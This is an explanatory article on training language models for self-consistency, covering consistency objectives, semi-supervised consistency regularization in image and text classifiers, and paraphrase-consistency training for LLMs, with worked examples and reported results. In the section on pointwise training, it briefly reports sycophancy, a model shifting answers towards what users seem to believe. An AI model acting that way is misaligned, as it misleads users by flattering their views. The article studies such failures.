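# Training language models for self-consistency

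## What it means to train a language model for self-consistency

Self-consistency training is a family of methods for training a language model to give compatible answers to related questions. A language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. This is written p_θ(y | x), the probability of answer y given prompt x, where θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each reply is sampled from this distribution, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Rewording the prompt changes the distribution. The distributions for "What is the capital of Peru?" and "Is Lima the capital of Peru?" often agree because the same text shaped the parameters behind both, but nothing in the set-up forces them to.

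### Training one answer at a time

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text and then refine its behaviour in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning they collect a dataset D of prompts paired with good answers and raise the probability of those answers:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

In reinforcement learning they let the model sample its own answer ŷ, score it with an outside reward (a human preference model, say, or an automatic check of a maths result), and adjust θ so that high-scoring answers become more likely:

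$$\max_\theta \sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\text{REWARD}(x, \hat y)\right]$$

The symbol 𝔼 means the average over sampled answers. Both formulas are pointwise objectives, meaning that each term in the sum depends on one prompt and one answer. A term that rewards "Lima" for the open question does not depend on the yes/no question.

In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) urge developers to optimise models for self-consistency, and trace several persistent failures to pointwise training, which judges each output separately. One is sycophancy, where a model shifts its answer towards whatever the user seems to believe. Each sycophantic reply can look fine alone, and the fault shows only when someone compares replies to two users with different opinions. They concede that pointwise training could produce consistent models if the data were regular enough,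 the model expressive enough and the coverage wide enough, but they expect coverage to fall short because developers have nearly used up the text they can easily get. They report no experiment that isolates pointwise training as the cause, so their diagnosis is plausible but unproven.

### Relations between answers

The alternative is to score groups of answers. Write x₁:ₙ for a group of n prompts and y₁:ₙ for the model's answers to them. Pres and colleagues use two tests, R on the prompts and S on the answers, and one rule: if the prompts stand in relation R, the answers must stand in relation S. Such a rule is a consistency relation. They turn it into a score φ (phi):

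$$\phi(x_{1:n}, y_{1:n}) = \mathbb{1}\left[R(x_{1:n}) \rightarrow S(y_{1:n})\right] - 1$$

The bracket equals 1 if the implication holds and 0 if it fails, so φ is 0 for answers that obey the rule and −1 for answers that break it. Prompts not related by R always score 0, because the rule does not apply to them. Any loss, reward or data filter built on a score like this is a consistency objective.

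The simplest relation is invariance, where the answer should stay the same when the prompt changes. Let R hold when two prompts ask the same thing in different words, and let S hold when the two answers mean the same. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) uses the word "consistency" in this sense. Equivariance is the case where the answer should change in a prescribed way. If a second prompt negates a yes/no question, the answer should flip, so a model that says "yes" both times is inconsistent. If f is the model and g is the change to the prompt, invariance requires f(g(x)) = f(x). Equivariance requires f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)), where g′ is the matching change to the answer (here, swapping yes and no).

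*Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed work from 2019 to 2025 and found no commonly agreed definition of consistency, with some definitions contradicting one another. The types it lists include negation, symmetry (swapping two inputs should not change the answer) and transitivity (if X implies Y and Y implies Z, then X implies Z), all of which fit the R and S form. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) defines consistency training more narrowly, as any procedure that encourages similar outputs across related inputs or samples without labelled targets. This definition fits invariance well, but it fits negation only if one of the answers is flipped before they are compared.

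### Four questions about Peru

We can ask a model about a single fact with four prompts: an open question, a paraphrase of it, a yes/no question, and the negation of that yes/no question. The relation S requires the first two answers to name the same city, the third to be "yes" exactly when that city is Lima, and the fourth to be the opposite of the third. Here are three sets of answers a model might give.

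| Question | Consistent and true | Consistent and false | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Peru? | Lima | Cusco | Lima |
| Which city is Peru's capital? | Lima | Cusco | Lima |
| Is Lima the capital of Peru? | Yes | No | No |
| Is it false that Lima is the capital of Peru? | No | Yes | No |
| Correct answers | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Score φ | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The Cusco column shows a consistent falsehood, a wrong answer that the model gives for every wording of the question and supports in its answers to every related question. It gets the same perfect score as the true column, and it scores higher than the inconsistent column, even though three of the four answers there are right. This happens because φ, unlike accuracy, compares the answers only with each other and not with the facts.

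Four true answers to these questions must be consistent, so a score of −1 still means that at least one answer is wrong, though it does not identify which one.

### Three ways to impose a relation

Pres and colleagues describe three ways to put φ into training. All of them keep a pointwise objective, written L(θ), alongside it.

The strictest approach is a hard constraint, which maximises L(θ) over only the parameter settings where the relation always holds. Ordinary training cannot do this directly, because it follows gradients, and φ jumps between 0 and −1 and so has no useful gradient. In practice, developers enforce hard constraints when the model answers, for instance by sampling groups of answers and discarding any group that breaks the relation. This leaves the parameters unchanged, so it is hardly training.

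The second is a penalty, which is the form to keep in mind:

$$\max_\theta \left[\, L(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{y_{1:n} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{1:n})}\left[\phi(x_{1:n}, y_{1:n})\right] \right]$$

θ denotes the model's parameters, and L(θ) is the pointwise objective, such as the log-probability of labelled answers. x₁:ₙ is a group of related prompts, y₁:ₙ is a group of answers sampled from the model, one per prompt, and 𝔼 is the average over those samples. φ is the score defined above, and λ ≥ 0 sets how much agreement counts. When λ is zero, this is ordinary training. As λ grows, training trades more of the model's fit to the data for agreement. Reinforcement learning can optimise the expression with φ as the reward, since it needs only the value of φ and not its gradient.

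For invariance there is a smoother option, which is to penalise the distance between the two answer distributions. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) writes as

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence between two probability distributions is zero when they are equal and grows as they differ more. Suppose a model gives Lima 90% and Cusco 10% for one wording of a question, and 60% and 40% for a paraphrase. The divergence from the first to the second is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. In the other direction it is about 0.31, so training can use either direction or the sum of both. Methods can also differ in which tokens (words or word fragments) they sum over. *Vernier* (2026), a method for causal-reasoning questions, sums only over tokens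 that can serve as the answer.

The third way is projection. It comes from Ganchev, Graça and colleagues (2010), in *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models*, who developed it for tasks such as tagging parts of speech with few or no labels:

$$\max_\theta \left[\, L(\theta) - \min_{q \in Q} D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta) \right]$$

Q is now the set of all distributions over groups of answers that satisfy the relation, and q is the member of Q nearest to the model. Training pulls the model towards q. (Pres and colleagues print a plus sign where Ganchev and colleagues have the minus. Read literally, a plus would reward the model for moving away from consistency.)

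With an all-or-nothing score like φ, the nearest q is the model's own distribution over groups of answers, with every inconsistent group removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to one. The divergence then equals −log of the probability that the model's answers are consistent under its original distribution.

Projection strengthens whichever answer the model already favours. Suppose Lima and Cusco are the only candidates, and on each of the four Peru questions the model gives the answer that fits Lima 80% of the time. All four answers fit Lima in 0.8⁴, or 41%, of groups, and all four fit Cusco in 0.16%. The other 59% are inconsistent. After projection removes them, Lima has 99.6% of the remaining probability. If the model instead gives the answer that fits Cusco 60% of the time, the same calculation puts about 84% on Cusco.

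Most existing methods approximate this in a single round, according to Pres and colleagues. Developers sample answers from the current model, keep the groups that pass the consistency check, and fine-tune the model on them. The kept answers are pseudo-labels, meaning the model's own outputs used as training targets.

### Anchors

All three forms include L(θ) because an objective made of φ alone has degenerate solutions, which score well without doing the task. For example, a model could give the same empty reply to every paraphrase of every question. An anchor is anything that ties the consistency objective to something outside it, and the choice of anchor matters at least as much as the choice of relation.

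Labels are the strongest anchor. *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (2026), which trains models on questions about images, gives a consistency bonus only when both answers in a pair are correct, so the Cusco column would get no bonus. This method requires a verifiable answer for every training question, and a developer who has those answers could also have trained pointwise.

Closeness to the original model is an easier anchor to provide, and ordinary reinforcement learning already uses it. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) subtracts a KL term from the reward to keep the model near an "anchor policy", its state before reinforcement learning began. The stated purpose is to stop the model from drifting into text that the reward model scores highly but that is poor or even gibberish. Closeness also discourages empty replies, since the original model rarely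 gave them. It does not correct the Cusco answer if the original model already gave that answer.

### Calibration and voting

Calibration is easy to confuse with consistency. A calibrated model is right on about 70% of the questions where its stated confidence is 70%. Pres and colleagues treat this as a kind of self-consistency between a model's statements about itself and its performance. They note that it is an odd kind, because nobody can compute the score from the model's outputs alone without knowing which answers were correct. A model could give 90% confidence for every wording of a hundred questions, be right on sixty, and pass every paraphrase check.

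The name causes a second confusion. In much of the field, "self-consistency" means a way of answering. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method, which samples many worked solutions to the same problem and returns the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. With 40 samples per problem, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method does not change the model's parameters. Because it pools samples from a single prompt, it cannot detect that a model says "Lima" to the open question and "no" to the yes/no question.

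Majority voting assumes that a model's correct answers tend to agree and its wrong ones tend to vary, but recent results cast doubt on this. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that with newer models the gains from voting level off early and sometimes turn into losses at high sample counts. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) explains that if the model's most likely answer is wrong, each extra sample makes that answer more likely to win the vote. It also found that the share of samples that agreed was no use for identifying the problems where voting would help. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five benchmarks, and none reliably beat a plain majority. These results are about voting when a model answers questions, so they don't carry over directly to training.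 The same worry still applies to training methods that use agreement as their signal, because they make much the same assumption.

### Why anyone wants it

Consistency is desirable partly for its own sake. Someone who asks a medical or legal question should get the same answer however they phrase it, and Novikova and colleagues count conflicting answers as a safety risk in critical systems. They also note that inconsistency can help, since variety is useful in brainstorming and visible contradictions prompt users to check what they read. Training that removes a model's contradictions but not its errors therefore removes one of the few warning signs users can see. Pres and colleagues do not ask for perfect consistency, and they leave open when consistency makes a model harmfully rigid.

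The other reason is that consistency can serve as a training signal that needs no labels. A broken relation reveals an error even when nobody knows the right answer, and a computer can generate millions of paraphrases and negations. Africa and Mani find such methods attractive because they are simple, scalable and largely label-free, but warn that "consistency is not the same as correctness". Pres and colleagues also hope that training on some relations will teach a model to respect others, much as instruction tuning taught models to follow instructions they had never seen.

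One objection is that training for self-consistency only moves the hard part, since someone still has to specify φ and collect the groups of prompts. Pres and colleagues reply that checking whether two answers agree is much easier than writing a correct one, so current models can do the checking. That seems right for paraphrases of a short factual question. It is less clear for long answers, or when the model judges its own work, as when it grades summaries it wrote and then trains on the grades. Improvement there depends, as they note, on good work being easier to verify than to produce.

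## Consistency regularization in semi-supervised learning

Training for consistency is older than chat models. Researchers first developed it for classifiers, networks that assign an input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". Because labels are expensive and raw images are cheap, semi-supervised learning trains a classifier on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones together. Consistency regularization uses the unlabelled examples by training the network to be invariant to small changes in the input, so that a photo shifted by two pixels keeps its class.

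Bachman and colleagues proposed consistency regularization in 2014, according to *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020). The main results date from 2016 to 2020 and come mostly from image classifiers with a few million parameters. Methods that combine consistency regularization with pseudo-labels dominated the field by the time of *DoubleMatch* (2022).

### Comparing a network with itself

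The Pi-model, which Laine and Aila (2016) describe in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, runs the network twice on every image. Each run uses its own random shift or flip and its own dropout (switching off a random subset of the network's units), so the two runs give different probabilities, p and p′, over the C classes. The loss for a batch of images B is

$$\frac{1}{|B|}\left[\,\sum_{i \in B \cap L} -\log p_i(y_i) \;+\; \frac{w(t)}{C}\sum_{i \in B}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\bigl(p_i(c) - p'_i(c)\bigr)^2\right]$$

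L is the set of labelled images, y_i is the correct class of image i, and p_i(c) is the probability that the first run gives to class c. The first term is a pointwise objective on only the labelled images, and the second is a consistency objective on all images. The second term's weight, w(t), starts at zero and rises over the first 80 epochs (passes through the data). Laine and Aila found that if the weight rises too fast, the network gets stuck in a degenerate solution and never learns to classify. Before the network has learned from the labels, the easiest way for it to make p equal p′ is to give every image the same prediction.

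Temporal ensembling, their second method, runs the network once per image and compares the output with a running average of its outputs from earlier epochs, Z ← αZ + (1 − α)p. This takes about half as long as the Pi-model, and the average is a less noisy target than a single run. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photos in ten classes, a network trained on only 4,000 labeled photos had an error rate of 34.85%. The Pi-model reduced this to 12.36% and temporal ensembling to 12.16%.

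The running average changes only once per epoch, which is slow on a large dataset. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, average the network's weights instead of its outputs. A "student" with weights θ learns as usual, and a "teacher" with weights θ′ supplies the targets:

$$\theta'_t = \alpha\,\theta'_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_t$$

Mean Teacher updates its teacher model after every training step. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the error with 250 labels was 27.77% for training on the labels alone, 9.69% for the Pi-model and 4.35% for Mean Teacher. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, Mean Teacher's error was 12.31%, no better than temporal ensembling.

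### Stronger changes, including paraphrase

These methods made gentle changes to the input. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (UDA; Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2019) kept the same kind of loss but made much larger changes. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, crops and flips gave 10.94% error, while RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen image edits, gave 4.32%. For text, UDA used back-translation, in which one model translates a review from English into French and another translates it back to produce a paraphrase. Training then pulls the class probabilities for the paraphrase towards those for the original, so UDA already uses a paraphrase loss, though for a classifier.

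FixMatch simplifies UDA. For each unlabelled image u_b, the network first sees a weakly altered copy (a flip and a small shift) and returns class probabilities q_b. If the highest of them reaches a threshold τ, that class becomes the pseudo-label q̂_b. The network then sees a heavily distorted copy, and the loss pushes it towards the pseudo-label. Over N unlabelled images,

$$\ell_u = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{b=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\max(q_b) \ge \tau\right]\cdot\left(-\log p_\theta(\hat q_b \mid \text{strong}(u_b))\right)$$

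The full loss is ℓ_s + λℓ_u, where ℓ_s is the ordinary loss on labelled images. On the small benchmarks, Sohn and colleagues set τ = 0.95 and λ = 1.

Suppose there is one labelled photo and two unlabelled ones, A and B. The labelled photo shows a cat, and the network gives "cat" 80%, so ℓ_s = −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22. For the weak copy of A, the network gives "dog" 97%, which passes the threshold, so "dog" becomes the pseudo-label. For the distorted copy of A, it gives "dog" only 60%, for a loss of −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51. For the weak copy of B, its top prediction is "horse" at 70%, which is below the threshold, so B contributes nothing. The unlabelled loss is (0.51 + 0)/2 ≈ 0.26, and the total is about 0.48. The next update makes the network more confident that A is a dog, even if A is actually a cat.

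The error rates below compare each method with the same network trained on the labelled examples alone. In the UDA rows, training starts from BERT, a 2018 language model, after further training on unlabelled text from the same domain.

| Method | Task | Labels | Error, labels only | Error, with method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDA | IMDb film reviews, 2 classes | 20 | 6.50% | 4.20% |
| UDA | Amazon reviews, 2 classes | 20 | 12.17% | 3.50% |
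| UDA | Yelp reviews, 5 classes | 2,500 | 32.39% | 32.08% |
| FixMatch | CIFAR-10 | 40 | 64.53% | 11.39% |
| FixMatch | CIFAR-10 | 250 | 41.92% | 5.07% |
| FixMatch | CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 13.64% | 4.31% |
| FixMatch | CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 400 | 79.79% | 49.95% |

The IMDb result is striking because a large BERT model trained on all 25,000 labels had an error of 4.51%. But much of the result is due to BERT. With a randomly initialised network, UDA with 20 labels only reduced the error from 43.27% to 25.23%. On five-class Yelp reviews, UDA barely improved a well-pretrained BERT, whose error remained above the 29.32% that a BERT model reached with 650,000 labels.

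Small differences in error between methods deserve little weight. Xie and colleagues report an error of 5.43% for UDA on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, but Sohn and colleagues got 8.82% when they re-ran UDA in their own code. With 40 labels, changing only the random seed moved FixMatch's error between 5.46% and 13.32%.

### What stops the constant answer

A network that gives every image the same probabilities has a consistency loss of zero. Of the usual safeguards, only the labelled loss penalizes this. With ten equally common classes, a constant output has an average cross-entropy of at least ln 10 ≈ 2.3 per labelled image. The other safeguards allow a constant output but make training less likely to drift into one.

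Stop-gradient treats the target as fixed when training computes an update. The update moves the prediction on the altered input towards the target without pulling the target towards a worse prediction. Temporal ensembling, Mean Teacher and UDA all treat the target as fixed, and FixMatch gets the same effect by using the top predicted class as the target. The Pi-model instead computes gradients through both predictions.

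At α = 0.999, each step moves the averaged teacher's weights a thousandth of the way towards the student's, so a few bad student updates barely change the targets.

The threshold keeps the unlabelled loss small at first, because an untrained network is rarely 95% sure of any prediction. Sohn and colleagues therefore needed no ramp-up. Lowering the threshold let in more errors. At τ = 0.25, the network used every unlabelled image, 6.39% of its pseudo-labels were wrong at the end of training, and the test error was 6.40%. At τ = 0.95, it used 98% of the images, 3.47% of those pseudo-labels were wrong, and the test error was 4.84%.

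These safeguards can still fail. When Sohn and colleagues replaced the heavy distortions with weak ones, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, close to the 10% of random guessing, even though training included the labelled loss throughout. With only 250 labelled images, a network can probably fit them and still give nearly every other image the same answer.

### Why agreement should help at all

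A model can assign two versions of a photo to the same wrong class, so consistency alone does not explain why this training raises accuracy. The usual explanation relies on the cluster assumption that examples of the same class lie close together in dense groups, with few examples between groups.

1. A small change to an input never changes its true class.
2. Chains of small changes link the examples of each class into a few large groups.
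3. The network gives the right class to at least one example in every group.
4. The network gives the same class to an input before and after any small change.
5. So the network gives the right class to every example.

The conclusion would follow even if the groups were small and numerous. Their size matters because it sets how many labels it takes to get one into each group. Xie and colleagues work this out for an idealised case. If a share P_i of the examples falls in group i, and the developer labels m examples at random, the chance that a new example belongs to a group with no label is

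$$\sum_i P_i\,(1-P_i)^m$$

With 40 randomly chosen labels, the expected share of examples in groups with no label is 1.5% if there are ten equal groups and 67% if there are a hundred. Xie and colleagues attribute the advantage of back-translation and RandAugment to their more varied changes to the input, which merge small groups into larger ones.

Real networks break the assumptions, above all by starting with wrong answers. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, prove a result that allows for this. A first classifier, G_pl, puts pseudo-labels on the unlabelled data. A second one, G, then fits those pseudo-labels while staying consistent between neighbours, meaning inputs that small changes can turn into the same point. The theorem needs two conditions. Separation says that a small change alters the true class for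 less than a fraction μ of examples. Expansion says that any small set V of examples within class i has a much larger set of neighbours, N(V):

$$P_i(N(V)) \ge \min\{c\,P_i(V),\,1\}$$

Here P_i(V) is the share of class i that lies in V. The pseudo-labels must also be wrong for less than a third of each class, and the expansion factor must exceed 3. Then the classifier Ĝ that best satisfies the combined objective obeys

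$$\text{Err}(\hat G) \le \frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{Err}(G_{pl}) + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

Strictly, c in this bound is the smaller of the expansion factor and 1 divided by the highest pseudo-label error rate in any class. If 15% of the pseudo-labels are wrong in every class, c is 5 and μ is 0.1%, the new classifier's error is at most 7.5% + 0.25%, about half the pseudo-labels' error. At c = 3 the first term equals the pseudo-labels' error, so the bound no longer guarantees an improvement.

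Consistency regularization works because correctly pseudo-labelled examples can outnumber the wrong ones near them. Suppose a classifier is perfectly consistent, and let V be the set of examples on which it reproduces a wrong pseudo-label. V has at least five times as many neighbours as examples, and at most 15% of the data has wrong pseudo-labels. So once V exceeds 15/(5 − 1) = 3.75% of the data, its correctly pseudo-labelled neighbours outnumber it. To stay consistent, the classifier has to repeat its error on all of those neighbours, so it would agree with more pseudo-labels if it classified both V and the neighbours correctly.

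All of this depends on wrong examples having neighbours that the model gets right. If a set of wrong examples has only wrong neighbours, expansion fails for that set, and there are no right answers nearby to correct it. For example, if a language model answers "Cusco" to every rewording of the question about Peru, training has no correct answer to spread. Wei and colleagues checked expansion on pictures from an image generator, because testing it requires access to the whole distribution. Their theorem describes the best possible classifier but does not show that training will find it.

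### Where it went wrong

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, use "confirmation bias" to mean a network's overfitting to its own incorrect pseudo-labels. They trained a network with plain pseudo-labeling, without consistency regularization. Its validation error on CIFAR-10 was 11.40% with 4,000 labels but 52.44% with 500. Training on the 500 labels alone gave a test error of 43.64%. The two 500-label runs differ in other ways too, but the pseudo-labels may well have done net harm. The network also grew more certain of its wrong predictions as training went on.

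Part of the trouble was that each batch contained too few labelled images. With 500 labels and batches of 100, a typical batch held one. Arazo and colleagues put at least 16 in every batch and added mixup, which blends pairs of images along with their labels, and the error at 500 labels fell to 13.68%. But the same method gave an error of 29.50% with a different network architecture. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also found that the bias gets worse as labels get scarcer, and that the accuracy of the earliest pseudo-labels matters most.

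The quality of the labelled examples matters as well as their number. Sohn and colleagues ran FixMatch with one labelled image per class, and the median accuracy was 78% when the images were highly typical of their class and 10% when they were outliers.

In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) tuned the labels-only baseline as much as the semi-supervised methods, with 1,000 trials each, and much of the methods' advantage disappeared. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the Pi-model reduced the error from 20.26% to 16.37%, whereas Laine and Aila had reported a drop from 34.85% to 12.36%. Oliver and colleagues also found that accuracy can fall badly when the unlabelled images come from classes that the labels don't cover.

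*RealMix* (2019) repeats the second test. The labelled images showed six kinds of animal, and a growing share of the unlabelled ones showed vehicles. Mean Teacher beat the labels-only baseline while the mismatch was small, but did far worse than the baseline once 75% or more of the unlabelled classes were vehicles. This is expected because a network with only animal classes has to classify a truck as an animal, and consistency training then reinforces that prediction. Mismatch isn't always harmful, though. Laine and Aila added 500,000 random web images to CIFAR-100, most of them from outside its hundred classes, and the error dropped from 26.30% to 23.62%. They had labels for all 50,000 original images, which probably kept the extra ones from doing harm.

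### What changes with language models

A classifier's answers come from a short fixed list, so they are easy to compare, and one class can easily hold 95% of the probability. A language model can answer "Lima", "It's Lima" or "The capital of Peru is Lima", and it splits its probability among them, so it may not give any single string enough probability to reach a threshold, even when it is confident of the answer. Training also requires a way to decide when two answers mean the same thing. Paraphrase losses for language models usually handle this by using short answers or by comparing whole distributions over words. Majority voting over sampled answers, as in the self-training of reasoning models, is a rough replacement for FixMatch's threshold.

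The labelled loss is often missing too, so nothing penalizes a model for giving the same answer to every input. Wei and colleagues prove that a classifier trained without labels still recovers the true groups, but not their names, if it must assign a reasonable share of the data to every class and the expansion and separation assumptions hold. For true and false statements, that would mean sorting them into two groups without knowing which group is the true one.

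The relations also include more than "same class", and some of them can partly replace the labelled loss. For example, requiring opposite answers to a question and its negation rules out answering "yes" to everything, which consistency across paraphrases alone would allow.

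## The same answer to reworded questions

For a language model, the counterpart of a shifted photo is a reworded question. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment*, define consistency over every way of phrasing one question. Pick two phrasings, $q_i$ and $q_j$, at random, sample an answer to each, and compare the answers:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{q_i,\,q_j}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_i \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid q_i),\; y_j \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid q_j)}\left[\text{sim}(y_i, y_j)\right]$$

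The function sim runs from 0 for answers that conflict to 1 for answers that agree. If sim takes only those two values, C is the chance that two people who word the same question differently get the same answer.

A model can have a low C even when rewording a question doesn't change its answer probabilities. Suppose it gives Lima 60%, Cusco 30% and Arequipa 10% for every wording. The KL divergence between any two wordings is zero, but two sampled answers match only 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time. If the model always returns its most likely answer, the answers match every time. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) measures consistency in this deterministic setting, so any variation comes from the wording, not chance.

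The flip rate also depends on how flips are counted. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) note in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* that if one of four paraphrases changes a model's answer, the flip rate is 25% per pair of original and paraphrase but 100% per question. Accuracy depends on the method of counting too. If a model answers a question and three of its four paraphrases correctly, its accuracy is 100% on the original wording and 80% averaged over all five wordings, and a majority vote over the five is correct. Robust accuracy, a stricter measure, is zero here because it counts a question only if the model answers every paraphrase correctly.

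A highly accurate model can still be very inconsistent. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but was consistent across a whole family of reformulations only 60.3% of the time. Most reformulations changed the logic of the question, for example with a double negation. For most models, the easiest reformulation was the passive voice, which changes only the wording.

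### Which questions count as the same

The definition of C depends on two decisions, which questions are paraphrases and which answers agree.

Rewording a question can add a presupposition, something that the question takes for granted. For example, "When did the founder leave the company?" might be reworded as "When did the company fire its founder?", which presupposes a firing. If the founder resigned in 2009, a good model answers "2009" to the first question and corrects the second. The answers differ, but the model has done nothing wrong because the questions aren't paraphrases. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that should exclude such pairs. Under this test, a paraphrase may not add information or conditions, or change any entity, time, place, number or relationship.

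Automatic paraphrasing can change the meaning of questions often enough to distort results. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) describes a language model that turned "What nationality was Person X?" into "What was the ethnic background of Person X?" On HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B matched the reference answer exactly on 37.0% of the original questions but only 27.4% of the paraphrases. When the paraphrasing model also saw the correct answer and had to keep it valid, Llama's score on the paraphrases was 36.4%, so nearly all of the apparent drop came from bad paraphrases. Training a model to give the same answer to a question and its bad paraphrase would teach it to ignore real differences between questions.

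Two yes/no questions about the same finding can have opposite correct answers. For example, if the answer to "Is there a pneumothorax?" (a collapsed lung) is yes, the answer to "Can you rule out a pneumothorax?" is no. An invariance loss on this pair would reward the model for answering both the same way, which means getting one wrong.

An ambiguous question can stay ambiguous in every wording. "What is the capital of Georgia?" can be answered correctly with Tbilisi, for the country, or Atlanta, for the US state. If a model gives each city half the time under every wording, the distance between its distributions is zero, so a KL loss doesn't change the model. But C is only 0.5, so a reward for matching answers pushes the model to settle on one reading, which would raise C to 1. Naming both cities every time would also raise C to 1 and would help the user more, but it would earn no extra reward.

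A customer who asks a bank's assistant how to close a savings account, and then asks again in other words, may get two different but correct sets of instructions. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems* treats this variation as acceptable in many applications, but not in fields such as finance, health and law, where users may need the same core information each time. Developers therefore have to choose the similarity function sim to suit the application.

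### Pulling two answer distributions together

The most direct training method is a KL penalty on two wordings of the same question. Write p for the distribution under wording A and q for the distribution under wording B. The symmetric KL loss averages the two directions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) + D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p)\right]$$

Suppose a question has three possible answers, and the model starts with the probabilities in the first two columns.

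| Answer | A, before | B, before | A, after one step | B, after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima | 70% | 40% | 60% | 54% |
| Cusco | 20% | 50% | 29% | 36% |
| Arequipa | 10% | 10% | 11% | 10% |

The divergence from p to q is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1), which is 0.392 − 0.183 + 0, or about 0.208. The divergence from q to p is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.7) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) + 0, or about 0.234. The loss is their average, 0.221.

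The last two columns show the probabilities after one gradient step of size 1, applied directly to the six scores that the model converts into probabilities. The loss falls to about 0.01, and Lima is now the top answer under both wordings. This happens because the model initially gave Lima a higher probability under wording A than it gave Cusco under wording B. If it had given Cusco 85% and Lima 5% under wording B, the two distributions would have converged at a higher probability for Cusco. In a real network the scores share parameters, so a step also changes the answers to other questions.

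Elazar and colleagues used a two-way KL loss on fill-in-the-blank facts. Sadanandan and Behzadan applied the loss above to MedGemma-4B, a Google model that answers questions about medical images. Rewording a question could greatly change this model's output. For one chest X-ray, its scores for "Yes" and "No" imply a 99.98% probability of "Yes" to "Is there pleural effusion?" but only 35% to "Is pleural fluid present?", which means the same thing.

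When they trained with the consistency loss alone, the model collapsed during the first pass through the data. It answered "Yes" to every question, and its accuracy fell to chance. They then added a labelled loss for the correct answer y:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} + \lambda\left[-\log p(y) - \log q(y)\right]$$

With λ = 1 and 500 pairs of questions, training reduced the number of flipped answers on 158 test questions from 23 to 7. Correct answers fell from 133 to 130, a change well within chance. On a separate Spanish X-ray dataset, flips fell from 13.6% to 7.8%. Sadanandan and Behzadan did not report a run with the labelled loss alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the consistency term. They found, however, that heavier weights on the labels reduced the gains in consistency, which suggests that the consistency term had some effect.

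### Fine-tuning on reworded instructions

Long answers are hard to compare as distributions, so Zhao and colleagues instead use paraphrases to build training data in two stages. They start from Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of more than 1,600 language tasks, each with a written instruction and many examples of inputs and correct outputs.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. The researchers use a language model to reword each task's instruction, then pair every rewording with the original inputs and outputs. They use ten wordings and ten examples per task. Their baseline model trains on a hundred examples with the original instruction, so both models see the same amount of data.

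The second stage is preference training, which teaches the model to favour better answers over worse ones:

1. The fine-tuned model answers the same input under each of the reworded instructions.
2. The same model grades each answer. The grade is 0 for the wrong type of answer, 1 for the right type but the wrong content, and 2 for a correct answer.
3. Each answer with a grade of 2 forms a pair with each lower-graded answer to the same input.
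4. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\text{pairs}} \max\bigl(0,\; \log p_\theta(y_{\text{worse}}) - \log p_\theta(y_{\text{better}})\bigr) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sft}}$$

A pair adds nothing to the loss once the model assigns the better answer a higher likelihood than the worse one. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sft}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the highest-graded answer.

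Zhao and colleagues call the grades "self-rewards", but the grading prompt includes the reference answer, so both stages use labels. The method is a pointwise objective on paraphrased data. It grades each answer separately, and neither stage scores agreement between two answers. The answers come to agree because training pushes them all towards the same reference.

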